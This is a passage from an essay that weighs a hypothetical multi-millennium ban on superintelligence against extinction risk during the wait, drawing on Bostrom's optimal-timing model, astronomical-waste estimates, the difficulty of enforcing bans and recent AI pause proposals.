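Suppose people like us have a 10% chance of ever aligning AI, and 5,000 more years of evolution would raise it to 90%. That increase is very generous, given how little natural selection changes people in that time. If the risk to humanity's survival were 8% a century, we would have only a 1.5% chance of lasting long enough to try, so waiting would reduce the overall chance of success from 10% to 1.4%. If the risk were 0.31% a century, waiting would raise the chance of success to 77%. Waiting improves the odds only if the risk is below about 4% a century. So even someone who accepts all the argument's biological premises should first ask how dangerous the world would be during the wait.

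### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. At the present rate, about three billion people would die during a 50-year delay.

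His paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. In its simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases their life expectancy if the risk $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

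Waiting a while can be better still, if research makes AI safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), $p_0$ the launch risk today and $r$ the rate at which research reduces it. The best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

For example, if a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Most of Bostrom's other cases also give delays of a few years. Old or ill people should want a shorter delay than young, healthy people. People who wouldn't bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years should want a somewhat longer delay.

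In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to benefit from haste by Bostrom's reasoning, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A critic commenting on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the forum version of Bostrom's paper, says that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and that people will still quote it in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replies that he endorses the paper's standpoint only as one part of a more plausible ethical view.

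That reply is fair, and the part he examines counts heavily against the evolutionary plan. Everyone alive today would be dead long before the 5,000 years were up, so for them the plan is the same as never building superintelligence. It would be in their interest only if the danger from AI were close to certain and research couldn't reduce it much. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is close to certain, but they hope biotechnology could produce better researchers within decades.

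Fewer people would die during the wait if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them no more than a delay of less than ten years does now. A ban could also allow narrow AI tools that design drugs but can't do much else. Over 5,000 years, ordinary researchers would probably make a lot of progress against ageing anyway.

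### Stars that nobody would reach

The calculation changes if people who don't exist yet also count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that settling our supercluster of galaxies one second sooner could allow at least ten trillion more human lives. He still concludes that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a small part of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

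The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and nothing beyond them. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share of reachable space lost per year is

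$$\frac{3}{16.5 \text{ billion}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5 \text{ billion}}$$

A delay of 5,000 years would lose us about one part in a million of what we could have reached, and a million years would lose one part in 5,500. The forum commenter who imagined a world state raising intelligence for a million years similarly said that 500 years without AI would lose us almost nothing on this scale. Competition from other civilisations could increase the loss. If they typically start a billion light years apart and expand at close to the speed of light, a million-year delay would let them take about 0.3% of what we could have reached.

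On this view of what matters, little would be lost by waiting even a million years, as long as humanity survives. But a 63% chance of extinction from natural causes would be about 200 times worse than even the 0.3% lost to competitors.

### Keeping a ban in force

A ban gets harder to enforce as technology improves. Suppose a training run that could produce superintelligence costs $1 billion today, and the cost halves every three years. After 50 years it would cost about $10,000, and the authorities would have to watch small businesses and private homes instead of a few companies. To avoid that, the ban would also have to cover better chips and research into more efficient methods. Bostrom warns that if a ban leaves such research alone, AI could advance explosively once the ban ends.

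He lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armed forces, and the work would then continue in secret with fewer safeguards. Some countries might sign an agreement and cheat. Strict enforcement would prevent cheating, but it might require controls that pushed the world towards totalitarian rule, and the ban might then become permanent. He worries less about a leading developer using a lead of a few months to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

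Nobody has kept any policy in force for 5,000 years. The Catholic Church has lasted about 2,000, and it has changed many of its positions in that time. If a ban had a 90% chance of surviving each century, it would have about a one in 200 chance of lasting 5,000 years. Even at 99% a century, the chance would be 61%. A single failure could defeat the purpose of waiting, because the first group to break the ban might build the superintelligence that everyone else had been waiting to build safely.

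The people who wanted to wait would also need the ban to end at the right time. A government strong enough to enforce it for thousands of years would have little reason to give up that power when somebody decided humans were wise enough. It would also control schools, research and perhaps reproduction throughout the wait, so it might shape the descendants' values more than evolution would.

### What people are asking for now

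AI is improving far too quickly for evolution to keep up. One common measure is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that this length doubles roughly every four months. If the trend somehow continued for one human generation of 28 years, the length would double 84 times.

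Current proposals would slow AI down for much less than a generation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Four months is a long time in this field, so such pauses could matter a great deal for safety, but they would be too short for human genes to change.

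Governments have agreed to measures short of a ban. On 29 September, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI, with the next exchange due by November.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they'll later be able to see it in existing systems. This is plausible, since governments usually regulate a technology after it has frightened them. An agreement made out of fear might last for decades, long enough for a lot of research and possibly for a first generation of enhanced researchers. A ban of 1,000 years would be much harder to maintain,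 because people would have to stay frightened of something that nobody had seen in all that time.

### How culture would change in the meantime

Five thousand years ago, writing was new and there were no coins or alphabets. Since then, the genetic scores that predict intelligence test results have risen by less than half a standard deviation, so almost all the differences between us and the people of that time are cultural. The next 5,000 years would probably be similar. If our descendants were better at aligning AI, it would mostly be because of what they had learned and how they organised their work.

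But research might progress slowly during a ban. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can examine it directly, and then to slow as they run out of tractable problems. Without such systems, researchers would have to rely on theory and weaker machines, and they might spend centuries perfecting methods for a kind of AI that nobody ends up building. Still, mathematicians got from Euclid to the computer in only about 2,300 years, so 5,000 years of theory could achieve a lot.

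Institutions might also improve, even if no one became cleverer or kinder by nature. If countries learned to settle disputes without threatening each other, companies and governments would have less reason to race once the ban ended.

But culture can also get worse. Greeks lost the use of writing for about 400 years after their palaces fell around 1200 BC. By the late Middle Ages, slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe, but merchants from the same region later shipped millions of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Moral attitudes can therefore move quickly in either direction. Opposition to slavery may have grown by about half a standard deviation per generation over the last two centuries. If attitudes moved by that much each generation in a random direction, after 180 generations they would typically be $0.5 \times \sqrt{180}$, or almost seven standard deviations,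 from where they started, and would be as likely to have become crueller as kinder.

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends a different kind of wait, which he calls "the long reflection". He thinks humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. The long reflection would rely on argument and experience instead of selection, and people with present-day genes could begin it.
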